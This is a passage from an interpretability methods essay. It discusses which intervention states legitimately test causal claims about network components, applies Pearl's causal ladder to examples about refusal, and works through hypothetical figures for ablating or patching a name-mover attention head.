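A third option is to let the claim determine which states an intervention may produce, much as Grant and colleagues let it determine whether a divergence is harmless. A claim about how the network normally produces an answer requires states close to normal ones, while a claim about controlling the network concerns any state the controller can create. This is compatible with Joshi and colleagues' advice that researchers state the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to know, and the *intervention class*, the set of manipulations that defines the estimand.

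This standard best explains why one experiment can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. But many claims are too vague to specify which states they cover. "Name mover" could describe what a head does in 15 templates, in all English text or in a damaged network. A researcher could also narrow the claim after seeing the result, so that whichever experiment they ran counts as a fair test. The standard therefore works only if researchers state the claim before they run the experiment.

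### Pearl's ladder

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a ladder devised by Judea Pearl. They illustrate it with a model that refuses some harmful requests.

| Rung | General question | Question about refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go with B? | Do certain activations predict that the model will refuse? |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Does setting these activations make refusals more frequent? |
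| Counterfactual | Would changing A have changed B in this case? | The model complied with this request. Which change to its activations would have made it refuse? |

Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher rung. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could interpret roughly half of the claims as going beyond what the method had established.

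Joshi and colleagues place ablation and patching on the intervention rung of Pearl's causal ladder and describe counterfactual claims as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Suppose a model has completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher asks what it would have answered if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". Under Pearl's three-step procedure, the researcher must infer the background factors behind the original run, change the activation, and work out the result with those factors unchanged. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching carries out only the second step, because it lacks a causal model for the other two.

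In medicine, it is hard to work out what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment, because nobody knows all the factors that affected the patient. This problem is much less serious for a network that researchers can rerun. The prompt and the weights determine the logits, and if the model picks its words at random, researchers can record the random numbers too, so they don't have to infer anything about the original run. The network's code is the causal model, and researchers can run it with the intervention to see what would have happened. They still have to decide whether to let later components respond to the change. Each choice addresses a different question, and researchers can answer either by rerunning the network.

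Joshi and colleagues' example of a necessity claim is that zeroing a group of components would have changed the output on one particular input. Comparing two runs is enough to check this. The average effect over many prompts, which they place on the lower rung, is the average of such comparisons, and it can hide opposite effects on different prompts. A head that raises the right answer's logit by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average effect of zero.

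Joshi and colleagues' caution is more convincing when the counterfactual concerns a concept. "Would the model have refused if it had not suspected a test?" does not specify which activations to change. A researcher can remove a direction and rerun the model, but the direction may encode more than the suspicion, so the intervention may be fat-handed. They are also right that an answer about one prompt does not extend to others, and that a successful intervention does not rule out a second mechanism. All three problems would remain even if every counterfactual about activations had a known answer.

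In their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues count "encodes" and "*the* circuit" as wording that can imply a counterfactual. But "encodes" is mainly a claim about content, and "*the* circuit" is mainly a claim that no other circuit exists. Papers that use these words may well overstate their evidence, but placing their claims on the counterfactual rung does not show what evidence they lack.

### Zeroing a name mover

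Whether setting a name mover's output to zero counts as a legitimate test depends on which of the three standards we apply. Suppose the head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" on one sentence. Of this, 0.5 is a constant boost to names that the head adds on every sentence, and the other 1.5 depends on the name being "Mary". Suppose also that later components make up for 60 per cent of any reduction in the head's contribution.

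| Intervention (hypothetical figures) | Removed | Restored by later components | Fall in the logit of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the head's output to zero | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Use its output from a sentence about Alice | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Use the Alice output and hold later components at their intact values | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

If only states that occur on real text count, the 0.8 result is legitimate only if the head's output is sometimes close to zero on such text. The nearly constant value that heads write when they attend to an attention sink is probably a more natural "off" state than zero. The 0.6 result is legitimate if only the individual activations have to be natural. If their combination must be natural too, neither the 0.6 nor the 1.5 result is legitimate, because each mixes activations from two sentences.

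If any state counts, all three figures correctly describe the network, but this standard gives no reason to prefer one as the measure of what the head does.

If the claim determines which states count, each figure is the right one for a different question. An engineer who wants to delete the head needs the 0.8, because the engineer's claim is about a network without the head. Someone who wants to know how much the name in this head contributed directly to the original answer needs the 1.5, although measuring it requires a combination of activations that no sentence would produce. The 0.6 measures how much the answer depends on the name in this head once the rest of the network has responded.

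These figures don't show that the head copies names in general, because they all come from one sentence and one replacement name. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to patch in the head's outputs for many names and check that each output raises the logit of the corresponding name.
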